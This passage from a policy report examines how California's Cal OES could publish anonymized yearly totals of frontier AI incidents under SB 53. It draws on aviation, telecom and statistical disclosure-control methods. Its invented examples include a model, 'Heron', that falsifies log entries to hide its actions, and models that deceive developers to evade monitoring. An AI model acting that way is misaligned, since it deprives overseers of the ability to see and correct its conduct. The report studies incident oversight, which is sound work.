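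Some countries also publish their own figures. The Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium's *More attacks, more reporting* (2026) reports 635 notifications for 2025, nearly 70% more than the year before, and attributes part of the increase to stricter reporting rules and better detection. A country can therefore identify itself even though ENISA keeps it anonymous, and an AI developer could likewise publish its own number of incidents.

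### CIRCIA's reports, which do not exist yet

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which Congress passed in 2022, will require organizations in sectors such as energy and finance to report serious cyber incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). They will have to report within 72 hours of reasonably believing that an incident has occurred, and within 24 hours of paying a ransom. They will also have to send updates when they learn something substantially new, until they have resolved the incident.

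The U.S. Code requires CISA to publish quarterly reports with "aggregated, anonymized observations, findings, and recommendations" based on these filings. California's clause requires only "information", so Cal OES might meet its requirement by publishing a total alone, but CISA would not.

CIRCIA also gives CISA several ways to share information before the next quarterly report:

- It must immediately check filings about ongoing threats for technical warning signs that it can anonymize and pass to other potential victims.
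- It must make filings available to the appropriate federal agencies within 24 hours.
- It must brief congressional leaders every month on the number of filings, any trends, and how the government has used the information.

The monthly briefing must separate required filings from voluntary ones, a distinction that Lendl found missing from the EU figures. CISA may base its public reports on the unclassified part of the briefing, so those reports could include this breakdown too.

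CIRCIA also has a stricter exception than SB 53 for companies that report elsewhere. A company that must give similar information to another federal agency can skip filing with CISA only if the two agencies have an agreement and a way to share the reports. CISA should therefore still receive the report, whereas Cal OES might never see one made through SB 53's federal route.

All of this depends on a final rule. CISA proposed the rule in April 2024 and missed its October 2025 deadline to finish it. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the rule went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still pending on 10 November. Until it takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report to CISA, so a quarterly report would have no mandatory company filings to describe. Many commenters asked for a narrower scope, so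 it is also uncertain how many organizations will have to file.

On 9 November, CISA updated its voluntary form to ask for the type of attack and to describe attackers' behavior in the terms of MITRE ATT&CK, a widely known classification. CISA expects this to help it connect incidents that would otherwise look unrelated. It hasn't said whether it will use the form under CIRCIA.

### The formats side by side

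| | ASRS | ENISA telecom report | CIRCIA | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who files | Thousands of individuals each month | Operators in 28 countries, through national authorities | Critical infrastructure organizations, once the rule takes effect | A handful of frontier developers |
| Reports | 106,087 in 2023 | 188 in 2024 | No mandatory filings yet | Possibly none for 2026 |
| Whose identity is hidden | The person who reported | The country and the operator | The organization that reported | The developer |
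| What the public gets | Edited accounts of single events | Totals by cause, service, equipment and size | Observations, findings and recommendations | Aggregated information of Cal OES's choosing |
| How often | Monthly newsletter and a searchable database | Yearly, plus an online tool | Quarterly | Yearly |
| Causes | In the reporter's words, unverified | As categories | Likely, as part of the findings | Optional |
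| Lessons for others | Yes | Few | Yes, as recommendations | Optional |

### Why thousands of filers make anonymity cheap

Airline and air-taxi pilots sent NASA 4,695 reports in February 2026. If each fact in a published account ruled out half of the remaining reports, a reader would need 12 or 13 facts to identify the report it was based on. If the account could have come from only five companies, two or three facts would be enough to identify the company.

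NASA can publish so much because it can usually hide the pilot's identity by removing the name, the date and the flight number, none of which other pilots need to learn from the mistake. However, some details narrow down the possible pilots more than others, and one unusual detail can identify a flight that was in the news.

Anonymizing a report removes much more useful information when the report is about a frontier developer. Engineers at other companies would want to know what the model was doing, which safeguard failed and how. A well-informed reader could use the same details to guess the company, so a regulator that wants to hide the company has to leave some of them out.

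Another advantage of ASRS is that the person who files a report usually isn't the one who has to fix the problem, so NASA can tell Los Angeles airport about its confusing pavement without exposing the pilot. Under SB 53, the company that files is also the one whose model or security failed, so naming the source of the problem would identify the filer.

### Why an account can teach more than a total

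If ASRS had existed in October 1974, it could have published an anonymized account of a single descent below a safe altitude, which a table of totals might only have counted. Every crew flying into Dulles could have learned from the account which clearance was easy to misread and what would happen if they descended too soon, and could have acted on it the same day.

The April 2026 issue of NASA's newsletter reports that 13 of February's 36 alerts were about airport facilities or procedures. A pilot can learn much more from one paragraph about a badly placed marking than from that count, which gives them nothing to act on.

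Individual accounts can also mislead, because readers tend to remember a vivid one whether or not it is typical. ENISA's totals showed that, among human errors, faulty updates caused users 20 times as much loss as cable cuts. A collection of anecdotes would not have established that, especially if the reports were voluntary and analysts chose the most interesting ones.

### What a regulator with a handful of filers could borrow

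The most useful feature to copy is probably CIRCIA's requirement to publish recommendations. A recommendation can convey the lesson of an incident while revealing very little about the incident. In the invented case of Larkspur, whose model Heron wrote false log entries to hide what it was doing, Cal OES could advise developers to store monitoring logs where a model can't alter them. Engineers at other companies could then check their own systems. They wouldn't learn how Heron had done it, and because the advice would be sensible for every developer, they couldn't easily tell which company had prompted it. SB 53 allows such advice.

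Cal OES could also send urgent warnings separately from its yearly report, as NASA does, so that developers don't have to wait until January to hear of a weakness they share. There are so few developers that an official could call each of them. SB 53 doesn't set up a procedure for such warnings. The warnings would have to be brief, because the developers receiving them would be the people best able to guess where they came from.

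Some of NASA's methods would be easier for Cal OES because it has fewer filings to handle. NASA's analysts call people who submit reports to clear up details, although they receive hundreds of reports each working day. Cal OES could call about every incident and also ask about the cause and the repair, which the four required items leave out. The Act doesn't require developers to answer, but many might prefer a conversation to having an official misunderstand their filing. Combining reports of the same event is also manageable with five filings, and it would keep one incident from appearing as two.

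NASA's database of narratives would be much harder to copy. Even a carefully edited account could point to one of a few companies, and an account of a single incident doesn't fit well with SB 53's word "aggregated". Cal OES could try to combine several incidents into one description, but it would need several similar ones.

Destroying the original reports, as NASA does, would also be a mistake in California. It protects volunteers from later inquiries, but SB 53's reports are mandatory, and the state may need them to show that a developer filed late or left something out. California would need a new law to waive penalties as the FAA does. It would also need one to make the reporting system fully independent of enforcement, because Cal OES can pass its filings to other state agencies.

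Independence may matter less where a regulator has plenty of reports. The UK's Civil Aviation Authority investigates pilots who enter airspace without permission and publishes the causes of these infringements. Its *Airspace Infringements* (2026) covers 1,136 infringements in 2025, drawing on mandatory reports and more than 1,000 submissions from pilots. With that many cases, the authority can describe common mistakes without identifying anyone.

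ENISA's statistical approach would work least well for AI safety reports. Its report covers 1,930 incidents over 13 years, yet a few large outages may still have reversed the trend from one year to the next. If Cal OES receives five filings in a year, each will be a fifth of the total, and a table of filings by cause would contain mostly ones and zeros.

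## Keeping firms anonymous when only a few file

Statistical agencies have published tables about businesses for decades while keeping each business's figures private, so their methods are the obvious place for Cal OES to start. *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control* (Hundepool, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2025), a guide from several European statistical offices, distinguishes two kinds of leak. In identity disclosure, a reader connects a published record with the company behind it, for example by recognizing Larkspur, the invented developer, in an anonymized account of falsified logs. In attribute disclosure, a reader learns something new about a company, as a rival would by working out from a table that Larkspur had reported seven incidents.

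Re-identification is the usual term for working out which firm an anonymized figure or account came from. It is much easier when few firms could have filed. If only six developers could have filed, a random guess is right one time in six, and any clue improves the odds.

The UK Government Analysis Function's *Statistical Disclosure Control for tables produced from surveys* warns that outsiders can often assume an eligible business appears in administrative data. SB 53 is a little safer in this respect, because anyone can list the main frontier developers without knowing which ones had an incident to report.

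### How a reader can work out the firm

Rivals that have also filed know more than the public does. *Magnitude tabular data*, a chapter of the handbook, gives the example of a region with two mining companies. If an agency publishes the region's total mining turnover, each company can subtract its own figure to get the other's exactly. If only two developers file, each can do the same with an incident total. More contributors help, but several companies could pool their figures, or one adviser could work for all of them. A law firm that prepared incident reports for three developers would know three of the numbers in Cal OES's total.

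Readers can also work out confidential figures by comparing publications. *Differential Privacy Overview and Fundamental Techniques* (Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani, 2024) gives the example of a company that announces an average salary of $500,000 for its 25 employees, then hires Rick and announces a new average of $505,000. Anyone who sees both averages can calculate that Rick earns $630,000, although neither average alone reveals anyone's salary.

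The yearly totals under SB 53 could expose a firm in the same way. In the earlier example, Larkspur switches to a federal reporting route and California's total falls from five to two. A reader who knows about the switch and assumes nothing else changed can infer that Larkspur had three incidents.

Changing categories is also risky. *Frequency tables*, another chapter of the handbook, shows two tables of working hours for the same people. One has a group for those who work under 20 hours and the other for those who work under 25. Subtracting one group's count from the other's reveals a single man who works between 20 and 24 hours. Cal OES could make the same mistake by redrawing its categories and republishing last year's figures under them.

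Readers can also combine tables from different agencies. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics and the states each publish figures from a shared census of employers. Webb, Protivash and colleagues (2025), in *Statistics-Friendly Confidentiality Protection for Establishment Data, with Applications to the QCEW*, warn that readers could combine a federal release with one state's release to undo another state's protections. California, New York and Illinois will have a similar problem, because developers may report the same incident to all three. If New York publishes the number of deception incidents, California does very little to protect developers by withholding it.

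Finally, readers can match a published detail to something they already know. In the 1990s, a Massachusetts agency released health records of state employees without their names. Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student, bought the Cambridge voter register for $20. Only six people in Cambridge had Governor William Weld's birth date. Three of them were men, and Weld was the only one of the three in his zip code, so she could pick out his medical records.

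The details that could identify a company in an AI incident are the date, the kind of incident and whether it involved internal use. Three of the four kinds require actual harm, which is likely to make the news. If Cal OES reported one injury from loss of control between April and June, a reader might be able to identify the company with a web search. Electrek identified fatal Tesla crashes this way. Some companies announce incidents themselves, as several did in 2026, so no search is needed.

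Details that look harmless separately can identify someone when combined. *Data De-Identification Guidelines (DDG)* (Aggarwal, 2025), a template for California's health departments, compares two tables about a medical provider with thousands of patients. A table showing that the provider saw two patients with heart disease identifies nobody, but one showing that both were Black girls under ten might be enough to identify them.

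### Minimum numbers and dominant firms

The simplest protection is to require a minimum number of contributors, usually three, and withhold any figure that has fewer. A figure with one contributor reveals that company's data, and if there are two, each can calculate the other's share. The agency must count a parent company and its subsidiaries as one contributor, or it could publish a figure that describes only one business.

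The threshold of three is a convention rather than a proven safe number. Ritchie (2022), in *10 is the safest number that there's ever been*, calls the choice of threshold "an unsolved problem" and notes that agencies commonly use ten. If Cal OES required ten developers and only six existed, it could not publish anything.

A minimum number of contributors also fails to protect a company that supplies nearly all of a total. *Magnitude tabular data* gives a hypothetical example of 51 mining companies, one of which has 99% of the turnover. The published total is then a very good estimate of that company's turnover, even though 50 others contributed to it.

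Agencies use a dominance rule or a p-percent rule to decide whether a figure is safe to publish. Under a dominance rule, a figure is unsafe if the largest few contributors supply more than a set percentage of it. Some agencies check only the largest contributor's share, which can leave that contributor's figure exposed. Suppose a total of 100,000 includes contributions of 50,000 and 49,000. The largest share is half, so the total counts as safe under a 90% limit. But the second company can subtract its own 49,000 and estimate the largest contribution at 51,000, which is only 2% too high.

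The p-percent rule tests that subtraction directly. Call the total X, the largest contribution x₁ and the second largest x₂. The total is unsafe if

X − x₁ − x₂ < (p/100) × x₁

The second-largest contributor can make the best estimate of x₁ by subtracting its own figure from the total, which gives X − x₂. This estimate is too high by X − x₂ − x₁, the left side of the formula. The agency chooses p, the smallest percentage error it will accept.

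Suppose three developers file seven, one and one incidents, and Cal OES wants to publish the total of nine. A developer that filed one can subtract its own incident from the total and estimate that the developer with the most incidents filed eight, which is 14.3% above the true number of seven.

| | p = 10 | p = 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest acceptable error, p% of 7 | 0.7 | 1.05 |
| Actual error, 9 − 7 − 1 | 1 | 1 |
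| Result | Safe | Unsafe |

This rule can work for incident counts because Cal OES has to protect the developer, and the number of incidents a developer reports can be large or small, like turnover. *Producing Safe Tables* calls dominance and p-percent rules "useless" for a table that only counts respondents, because each respondent adds one to the count and so none can dominate it. That objection would apply here if each incident were a respondent.

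The formula also assumes that the rival knows nothing about the remaining developer. If Cal OES added that three developers had filed, the rival would know that the third had filed at least one incident. It could then lower its ceiling for the largest from eight to seven, the correct number. It couldn't be certain of this, because the other two might have filed six and two, but the 14.3% margin would have disappeared. Publishing the number of developers that filed can therefore weaken the protection of the other figures.

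Agencies often say which rule they use but keep the value of p secret. *Methods for Tabular Data*, a chapter of the Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology's *Report on Statistical Disclosure Limitation Methodology* (2005), shows why. Suppose readers can calculate that a withheld figure is between 80 and 120. If they also know the agency protected it by exactly 20% in each direction, they can conclude that it is 100.

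### Withholding a second figure, or merging categories

When a figure fails a test, the agency can withhold it, but readers may be able to calculate it from the rest of the table. In the handbook's example, a sector total is 56,600, and the agency publishes figures for two of the three subsectors, 47,600 and 8,002. Subtracting these from the total gives the missing figure, 998. The agency therefore has to withhold a second figure that was safe on its own, a step called secondary suppression.

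Readers can often still narrow down the missing figures. Suppose an agency withholds all four inner figures of a two-by-two table but publishes the row totals, 7 and 3, and the column totals, 6 and 4. The top-left figure can't exceed its column total of 6. The figure below it can't exceed its row total of 3, and the two must add up to 6, so the top-left figure must be at least 3. The agency has to check whether a range of 3 to 6 is wide enough to keep the firms anonymous.

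Secondary suppression removes a lot of information even from very large datasets. The employer census that Webb and colleagues studied covers more than 10 million workplaces, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics withholds about 60% of its roughly 3.6 million figures.

*Statistical Masking*, guidance from California's health agency (CalHHS), recommends merging categories first, then withholding any figures that are still small. Cal OES could combine months into a year or group the three kinds of incident whose definitions require harm. The published figures would be accurate and still add up, and the method is easy to explain to legislators. Readers lose detail, but they can see that the categories are broad, whereas they might misread a blank cell as a zero.

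### Adding random noise

Subtraction works because published figures are exact. Fioretto and colleagues argue that no exact, predictable method can protect people through repeated releases, so an agency must add some randomness. The leading method is differential privacy, which limits how much one record can affect what an agency publishes.

Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ by one record, and let M be the random process that turns a dataset into a published figure. The process is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

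Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

A smaller value of ε (epsilon) gives stronger protection. At ε = 1, including a record can make any result at most 2.72 times as likely. A rival that was 50% sure the record was in the data could become at most 73% sure after seeing the result. The limit holds even if the rival knows exactly how the process works, so an agency can publish its method in full, including the value of ε.

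The standard way to protect a total is the Laplace mechanism. The agency first works out the sensitivity, which is the most that one record could change the total. It then adds a random number from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetrical and peaks sharply at zero. The scale of the distribution is the sensitivity divided by ε, and its standard deviation is about 1.4 times the scale.

SB 53's yearly report has to keep developers anonymous, so the agency would have to protect all of a developer's incidents together. *Bounding User Contributions for User-Level Differentially Private Mean Estimation* (2025) defines this stronger version of differential privacy, in which the two datasets differ by everything one user contributed. If a developer may file up to five incidents, the sensitivity is five, compared with one when each incident is treated as a separate record.

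| What the noise hides, at ε = 1 | Standard deviation of the noise | Chance that a total is wrong by four or more |
|---|---|---|
| One incident | 1.4 | 2% |
| A developer with up to five incidents | 7.1 | 45% |

Suppose the true total is four. With the larger amount of noise, the result would often be negative. Cal OES could change negative results to zero and round the rest without weakening the protection, but it would then report zero incidents about 25% of the time. A legislator could not tell that the true number was four. The same noise would hardly matter in a total of 4,000.

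The smaller amount of noise would keep the total useful, since the rounded figure would be within one of the truth about 78% of the time, but it wouldn't hide a developer with several incidents. The protection weakens exponentially as the number of records grows. For a developer with five incidents, the factor of 2.72 becomes 148, and a rival that started out 50% sure could in principle become 99% sure. Repeated reports weaken the protection in a similar way. If Cal OES used firm-level noise at ε = 1 every year for five years, the combined ε for a developer that might appear in all five reports would also be five.

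Webb and colleagues think ordinary differential privacy suits business data poorly because it hides whether a company is in the dataset, and a large employer's existence is already public. They instead hide the exact size of each company's figures. That is sensible for wages and employment, but it wouldn't solve Cal OES's problem, because whether a developer reported any incident may be the most sensitive fact in the data.

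Differential privacy also doesn't make re-identification impossible, although software vendors may promise that it does. NIST, the US standards agency, has published guidelines to help organizations judge such promises. Any method that adds noise would pose another problem for Cal OES, because SB 53 requires the agency to report information about incidents it has reviewed. The Act doesn't expressly forbid a deliberately inaccurate total, but the Legislature probably didn't expect one.

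### Six developers and four incidents

Suppose that California has six frontier developers, all invented, and that they report four incidents in a year. Cal OES has these confidential figures:

| Developer | Deception, internal use | Deception, other use | Loss of control causing injury, other use | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larkspur | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Bramble | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Campion | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
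| Foxglove | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sorrel | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Teasel | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Cal OES removes the names and drafts a table for the public. The numbers in brackets, which Cal OES wouldn't publish, show how many developers are behind each figure.

| Kind of incident | Internal use | Other use | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 2 (1) | 1 (1) | 3 (2) |
| Loss of control causing injury | 0 (0) | 1 (1) | 1 (1) |
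| Total | 2 (1) | 2 (2) | 4 (3) |

Only the overall total combines reports from three firms, so the other eight figures fall below the usual minimum of three. Withholding just the smallest figures wouldn't hide them. If Cal OES published the overall total and the three deception incidents, readers could subtract to find the one injury.

Merging categories doesn't make the breakdown publishable either. If Cal OES drops the distinction by use, it is left with three deception incidents from two developers and one injury from one developer. If it drops the kinds instead, it is left with two internal incidents from one developer and two others from two developers. No way of dividing four incidents would work, because each category needs incidents from three different developers. Two categories need at least six incidents, and a table with all four of SB 53's kinds needs at least twelve.

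The overall total also has to pass the tests for a dominant firm. Larkspur reported half of the incidents, well below a 75% limit. For the p-percent rule, the calculation is 4 − 2 − 1 = 1, which is 50% of Larkspur's two incidents, so the total passes for any p up to 50. But passing is less reassuring when the numbers are this small, because even a very good guess can have a large percentage error. Bramble can subtract its own incident from the total and conclude that Larkspur reported at most three, only one more than the actual number.

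Under the standard rules, Cal OES could publish only one line: "Critical safety incidents reviewed: 4." Adding enough noise to hide any one firm's reports would make even that count unreliable. Cal OES could also publish general recommendations without releasing more figures.

The regulator could also wait until it had enough incidents for a breakdown. For example, it could publish the total every year and the kinds of incident every three years, provided that at least three developers had reported incidents of each kind by then. The periods shouldn't overlap. If one table covered 2027 to 2029 and the next covered 2027 to 2030, readers could subtract one from the other to get the breakdown for 2030.

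### What "anonymized" could mean

SB 53 doesn't define "anonymized", so Cal OES could interpret the word in several ways and produce quite different reports on the same six developers.

| Reading of "anonymized" | What Cal OES could publish |
|---|---|
| The report omits names | The whole table of kinds and uses |
| Readers can't identify the developer from public information | The total and perhaps the number from internal use |
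| Even a determined rival can't learn about another developer | Possibly not even the total |

Anonymizing a report probably requires more than removing names. If that were enough, Cal OES could replace "Larkspur" with "the developer of Heron", even though that phrase identifies the company. According to the July 2025 committee analysis, the summary would not reveal which developer was concerned, and a report can reveal that without naming anyone. The Act gives some support to the narrower reading, since it doesn't mention re-identification and its exclusions don't cover a company's reputation.

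A test based on a determined rival is closer to official practice for business statistics, where the handbook treats competitors as the most likely intruders. But it would be too strict for SB 53. If only two developers file, each can subtract its own incidents from the total to learn how many the other reported, even if Cal OES publishes nothing else. The agency would therefore have to withhold the total in years with few incidents, which could be most years. It is hard to believe that the Legislature required an annual report that would usually have to be empty.

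The middle reading therefore seems best. It keeps journalists, customers and investors from identifying companies, though a rival may still learn a little from its own records. Aggarwal's guidelines take a similar approach to individuals, treating rare characteristics as riskier when the general public can find them "without any special or privileged knowledge." The guidelines don't apply to Cal OES or to companies, but they show how another California agency approaches the same kind of problem.

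The choice matters for the six developers. Both internal-use incidents came from Larkspur, so that count doesn't meet the minimum of three contributors. But if nobody outside Larkspur has heard of the incidents, readers can't connect the count with a particular company, and Cal OES could reasonably publish it. A reader could probably match the injury to a news story about Campion, so Cal OES would have to leave out that category. It would also have to leave out the number of deception incidents, because readers could use it to work out the injury count by subtraction.

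The same reasoning applies to a year with one incident. Under the minimum of three, Cal OES would withhold the total. Under the middle reading, it could publish the total, since the public couldn't tell from "one incident" which of the six developers had reported it. Withholding the total wouldn't hide much, because if Cal OES reported zeros and withheld any total from one or two developers, readers could infer from a missing total that one or two had filed.

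Because the Act is silent, Cal OES can choose among these readings without a new law, and it can be stricter than it needs to be. It should write down its test before it sees the year's incidents, because it could otherwise be tempted to withhold more in an embarrassing year. It should also explain its approach in the report, because Hundepool and colleagues warn that people who see small numbers in a table may assume that the agency hasn't protected anyone. A developer that believes this may put less in its "short and plain statement" the next time it files.

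### When the company has already disclosed the event

Suppose Campion held a press conference about its injury in May. Cal OES still has to count the incident, or the total would be wrong. It is less clear whether the report can link the incident to Campion, since the incident is already public.

Readers who made the connection would still learn that Campion had filed a report and that Cal OES agreed the event met the legal definition. That would be useful, given the doubts about the Hugging Face break-in, but the information comes from a confidential process. If Campion has publicly said that it reported the incident to Cal OES, only the agency's judgment remains private, and the case for secrecy is much weaker.

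Statistical agencies sometimes ask a company for a waiver to publish a figure that might expose it. They then apply the p-percent rule to the largest company that hasn't given one. For European trade statistics, agencies give special protection only to companies that ask for it. SB 53 provides for neither approach. A company could presumably allow Cal OES to publish its own trade secrets, but the requirement to anonymize applies to the whole report, and one company's consent probably couldn't remove it. Campion could more simply publish its own filing, which SB 53 doesn't prohibit.

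After Campion's announcement, Bramble can subtract both Campion's incident and its own from the total, so it knows that the other four developers reported exactly two. The p-percent calculation becomes 4 − 1 − 1 − 2 = 0, so the total fails for every value of p. If Bramble also announced its incident, and Foxglove, Sorrel and Teasel each announced that they had none, the public would know that Larkspur had two, even though Larkspur had announced nothing.

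Cal OES can prevent this only by withholding the total, which would let any developer block the state's report by issuing a press release. *Magnitude tabular data* describes a similar problem, in which 99 of the 100 companies in a figure have already published their own numbers, so anyone can calculate the last one. It discusses whether an agency should therefore require at least 101 contributors for every figure, and advises against minimums above three in normal circumstances. A sensible policy for Cal OES would be to search for company announcements and news stories shortly before publication, remove any category that readers could now trace to a developer, and keep the total.

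## What a published total can and cannot tell outsiders

If Cal OES removes every category that readers could trace to a developer, the public may get only one total for the year. The four kinds of critical safety incident are narrow, so a total above zero would still mean that at least one serious event took place and that Cal OES agreed it met the definition.

Outsiders can also check the total against what they already know. Volunteers keep public databases of AI incidents, and *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests that policymakers should support them as a check on companies' reports. Suppose a database lists four events in 2027 that seem to qualify, and Cal OES reports two. At least two of the four are missing from the state's count, and a journalist can ask why. If Cal OES instead reports six, at least two incidents are missing from the database. That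 would be unsurprising, because *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) finds that public databases are best at picking up dramatic harm to vocal victims. They could easily miss a case inside a company where a model deceived its developer.

### What aggregation removes

A total leaves out at least seven details that outsiders might want. Cal OES doesn't necessarily have all of them either.

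| Missing detail | Question that outsiders can't answer | Does Cal OES know? |
|---|---|---|
| Firm | Do a company's public safety claims match its filings? | Yes |
| Model | Are customers still using the model that failed? | Only if the developer mentions it |
| Date | Did the incidents follow a particular release? | Yes |
| Severity | Did an incident injure one person or hundreds? | Probably, from the reasons it qualifies |
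| Cause | Could other companies' models fail in the same way? | Only if the developer explains it |
| Recurrence | Has this company had the same failure before? | Only if its filings are detailed enough to compare |
| Response | Has the developer fixed the problem? | Only if the developer mentions it |

The firm's name matters most for checking what companies say about themselves. Suppose Larkspur, the invented developer, tells customers that its models have never deceived it to get around monitoring, and Cal OES reports three deception incidents. Larkspur may be telling the truth, or all three incidents may be its own. SB 53 bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the state can compare Larkspur's claim with its filings, but customers can't.

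Outsiders do make these comparisons when they have named documents. In September 2026 the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, said that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, but had not published them for its latest models. The watchdog thought this might break SB 53, according to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). The Midas Project could make this accusation because OpenAI's name was on both the commitment and the models.

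Without dates and causes, readers also can't tell whether a fix worked. Two deception incidents at Larkspur could be unrelated, or the second could have happened because Larkspur's fix for the first one failed. A failed fix would be a good reason to distrust Larkspur's next one.

### A year with no reports

A total of zero for a year is compatible with a fairly high rate of incidents. If reported incidents happen independently and at a steady average rate of λ a year, the probability of a year with none is e^−λ. About 37% of years would have no reports if the average were one a year, and about 5% if it were three.

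Three a year is therefore the upper limit at 95% confidence, because any higher rate would produce a total of zero in fewer than one year in twenty. The probability that the true rate is below three also depends on what the reader believed beforehand, so it may not be 95%.

A published total counts only reported incidents. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* describes four steps, in which someone detects an incident, recognizes it as an AI failure, records it and reports it. An incident can drop out at any step. If 70% of incidents got through each one, only 24% would get through all four. Nobody knows what share of incidents frontier developers report, but if it is a quarter, a published total of zero for a year is compatible with an average of 12 qualifying incidents a year.

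These limits depend on assumptions that could easily be wrong:

- **Independence.** One flaw can cause several incidents. If incidents come in groups of four, a zero allows three groups a year, or 12 reported incidents.
- **Equal chances of being reported.** If one developer never files, the total contains no information about that developer, and multiplying by four doesn't correct for it.
- **A steady rate.** Two years of zeros would lower the limit to 1.5 a year, and five years would lower it to 0.6. But AI models change so quickly that incidents in 2027 may be a poor guide to 2031.

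### A rise from three to nine

If Cal OES reports three incidents one year and nine the next, the reported total has tripled, but this is weak evidence that the underlying rate of incidents went up.

If the rate didn't change, each of the 12 incidents was equally likely to fall in either year, and the probability that at least nine fell in the second is 299/4,096, or 0.073. Many researchers count a result as statistically significant only if this one-sided probability is below 0.05. A rise from three to ten would just pass, at 0.046. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of a quarter to a seventeenfold rise.

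The evidence is even weaker if incidents occur in groups. If they came in threes, the rise would be from one group to three, and even with no change in the underlying rate, there would be a 31% chance of at least three of the four groups falling in the second year.

Even a rise too large to be due to chance could have several explanations. In each row of this table of invented figures, the published total rises from three to nine.

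| What changed | Qualifying incidents | Share reported | Hours of model use | Qualifying incidents per million hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models became more dangerous | 12, then 36 | 25% both years | 10 million both years | 1.2, then 3.6 |
| Companies reported more | 12 both years | 25%, then 75% | 10 million both years | 1.2 both years |
| Companies used models more | 12, then 36 | 25% both years | 10 million, then 40 million | 1.2, then 0.9 |

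In the second row, only the reporting improved. A developer might have improved its monitoring, or searched its old logs after reading about an incident elsewhere, as several did after the Hugging Face break-in. Matias and Zhang argue that transparency efforts will be unreliable until there are standards for reporting and analyzing incidents. Without such standards, companies may change their practices from year to year without readers of the total knowing.

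In the third row, the total tripled even though the models became safer per hour of use. Readers can't see this without a measure of exposure, which is the amount of activity behind the count. SB 53 doesn't require developers to report one to Cal OES, and NHTSA's crash data also lack one.

Choosing a measure would be harder for AI than for cars. Hours of use might suit deception, but the number of stored copies might be better for theft, because thieves can steal the weights of a model that nobody is using. Developers could publish either figure themselves, though rivals might learn a good deal about how a company does research from its hours of internal use.

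### Six incidents at one company or at six

A total of six incidents could mean that six developers each reported one, or that one developer reported all six. The first pattern suggests a weakness throughout the industry, which might need a new rule for everyone, while the second suggests looking closely at one company.

The second pattern would be hard to attribute to chance. If all six companies had the same exposure and the incidents were independent, the chance of all six incidents happening at one company would be 1 in 7,776. But that company may not be the most dangerous of the six. It may have reported one fault six times, or be the only one that monitors its models properly.

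If Cal OES published the number of developers that filed, outsiders could distinguish the two patterns without any developer being named. This would weaken anonymity somewhat, especially if only one developer filed.

### The argument from candor

The main argument against naming companies is that they would be less candid if the public could use their reports against them. The best evidence for this argument comes from aviation, where NASA's confidential system has collected millions of voluntary reports.

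This is good evidence that people will admit mistakes if they have enough protection. It is weaker evidence about the effect of anonymity alone, because NASA's independence and the FAA's waiver of penalties also encourage reports. The number of reports doesn't show how many people would still file with only one of these protections.

European aviation is a closer match for SB 53 because some of its reporting is mandatory. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) points to an EU regulation that combines mandatory and voluntary reporting, the removal of identifying details, and a "just culture", in which people generally aren't punished for honest mistakes. The paper contrasts this with the Biological Weapons Convention, where worries about exposing intellectual property have led to under-reporting. The EU example shows that regulators can require reports and still protect those who file them, but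 it doesn't show how much reporting would fall if the names became public.

*Beyond Training* (2026) draws a different lesson from aviation and recommends separating reporting from liability, and separating the companies that operate a technology from its regulators and accident investigators. It warns that otherwise companies may suppress reports or regulators may politicize them. SB 53 provides anonymity but not these other protections. A company that fears a lawsuit from the Attorney General gains little from an anonymous yearly report, because the Attorney General can see the original filing.

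Pilots can decline to report to NASA, but developers have to report under SB 53. The argument that confidentiality encourages candor is therefore strongest for decisions the law leaves to the developer, such as how closely to monitor its models, whether a borderline event qualifies, and how much to put in the "short and plain statement". The maximum fine of $1 million is at most 0.2% of a large developer's yearly revenue, so bad publicity could easily cost more than the fine.

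Companies can have reasons not to report even when they stay anonymous. New York's law will also keep companies' names out of the public report, but Matias and Zhang argue that the law gives some organizations an incentive to avoid reporting. They propose making reports cheaper to file and setting strong conflict-of-interest standards.

Some evidence also suggests that companies will report under their own names. NHTSA names every company in its crash data and still receives thousands of reports a year. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed incidents in 2026 that SB 53 didn't require them to report. But outsiders revealed other incidents, so a developer may have disclosed an incident because it expected someone else to reveal it otherwise.

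### The evidence that naming deters

The best evidence for naming violators comes from workplace safety. In 2009 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) began issuing press releases about workplaces where its inspectors had found serious violations. Johnson (2020) found in *Regulation by Shaming* that one press release improved compliance at other workplaces as much as 210 additional inspections would have.

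A simple before-and-after comparison couldn't have shown this, because the workplaces OSHA publicized were among the worst. Economist Matthew Johnson instead used OSHA's penalty cutoff for publicity. The agency generally issued a press release only if penalties reached $40,000 in most regions and $45,000 in the rest. A workplace with $41,000 in penalties is probably much like one with $39,000, but it was much more likely to be in the news. OSHA hadn't announced the cutoff, so employers had little chance to stay just below it.

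According to Johnson's 2017 draft, regional offices didn't always follow the rule, but the probability of a press release jumped by 25 to 30 percentage points at the cutoff. OSHA sent the releases to local newspapers and trade publications, so Johnson counted the violations inspectors found over the next three years at workplaces in the same sector within 5 kilometers of the publicized one. He could avoid a biased sample by focusing on inspections OSHA had planned in advance rather than those that followed a complaint or accident.

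In the draft, a press release reduced violations at these neighbors by 1.7 per inspection, or 73%. Serious accidents also became less common. An earlier study had found that inspecting a workplace reduced later violations there by 28% to 48%, so reading about a neighbor's violations apparently had a larger effect than being inspected. Johnson's 2022 slides report improvements up to 50 kilometers away. The average improvement across that wider area was about 75% of what OSHA would have achieved by inspecting every workplace.

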